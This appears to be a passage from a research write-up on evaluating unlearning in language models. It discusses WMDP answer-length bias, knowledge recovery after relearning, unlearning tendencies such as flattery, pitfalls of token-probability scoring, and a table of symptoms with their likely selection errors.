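Some multiple-choice questions give away their answers through the length of the options. Among 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions, Sondej and Yang found that the correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions (52%) where relearning raised accuracy, but in only 1 of the other 7 (14%). If length had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 9% of the time, so the pattern is only suggestive. But always choosing the longest option would score 43% (12 of 28) on these questions, so the usual 25% baseline for guessing may be too low.

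Overlapping questions are also a problem, because fine-tuning on one can teach the answer to another. Deeb and Roger therefore removed duplicates from WMDP, along with questions that test a skill instead of a fact.

Recovery also depends on how the model learned the facts. When they taught the model birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for Gradient Difference and for training on wrong answers, compared with at least 88% for pretrained facts. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. This was only one dataset, and RMU's recovery rate on it was still high. Even so, TOFU also inserts its facts by fine-tuning, so success on it is weak evidence that the same directions would work for knowledge from pretraining.

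### What changes for a tendency

A tendency such as flattery can't be split into independent facts, because every flattering answer demonstrates it. Fine-tuning on some of those answers therefore teaches the behaviour again. In the animal abuse experiments by Sondej and colleagues, relearning raised the per-token score of the Llama model unlearned with RepSelect from 12.8% to 17.8%, above the original model's 15.6% before any fine-tuning. The fair comparison is with the original model after the same fine-tuning. That comparison can show that one method resists relearning better than another, but not that unlearning removed the tendency.

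Each harmful prompt in the test should also have a harmless counterpart. If an edit makes a model less likely to explain how to drown an animal, the test should also check whether the model still explains how to bathe one. If both answers become equally unlikely, the edit has probably affected the subject or the form of the request. For flattery, the counterpart can be a prompt in which the user is right, because a model that disagrees with everyone would otherwise pass.

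Token scores are ambiguous for long answers. Sondej and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities and give a 13% reduction on animal abuse as an example. Over 50 tokens, this makes the recorded answer about a thousand times less likely. But the score would also fall by 13% if only the first token's probability changed, from 90% to about 0.09%. The model would then rarely begin a cruel answer, but it could finish one as easily as before.

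Scoring the probability of a whole recorded answer, by contrast, exaggerates small changes. The sycophantic answers have a median length of about 296 tokens, so making each token 1% less likely makes a typical answer about 20 times less likely, even if only the style has changed. We should therefore also judge whether complete responses that the model writes to new prompts show the tendency.

### Symptoms and likely errors

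The same symptom can have several causes, so the table lists the selection error to check first.

| Symptom | Likely selection error |
|---|---|
| Random directions forget as much at equal damage | The selection adds nothing, and training on the forget set does the work |
| Selected features beat random features but not random directions | The score measures something other than what the edit changes |
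| Little forgetting before the damage limit | The filter protects the target's own directions, or the retain set contains the target |
| Harmless questions on the same subject suffer | The directions represent the subject, and the retain set contains too little of it |
| Empty or incoherent answers | The edit suppresses directions needed for writing, or suppresses them too strongly |
| Knowledge returns after fine-tuning on other facts | The update acted mainly on directions shared by many facts |
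| Forgetting disappears in another wording or language | The directions represent particular words or a format |
| Recorded harmful answers become unlikely, but new ones do not | The directions represent details of the examples instead of the tendency |
| Harmful answers and their harmless counterparts decline together | The directions represent the situation that both share |
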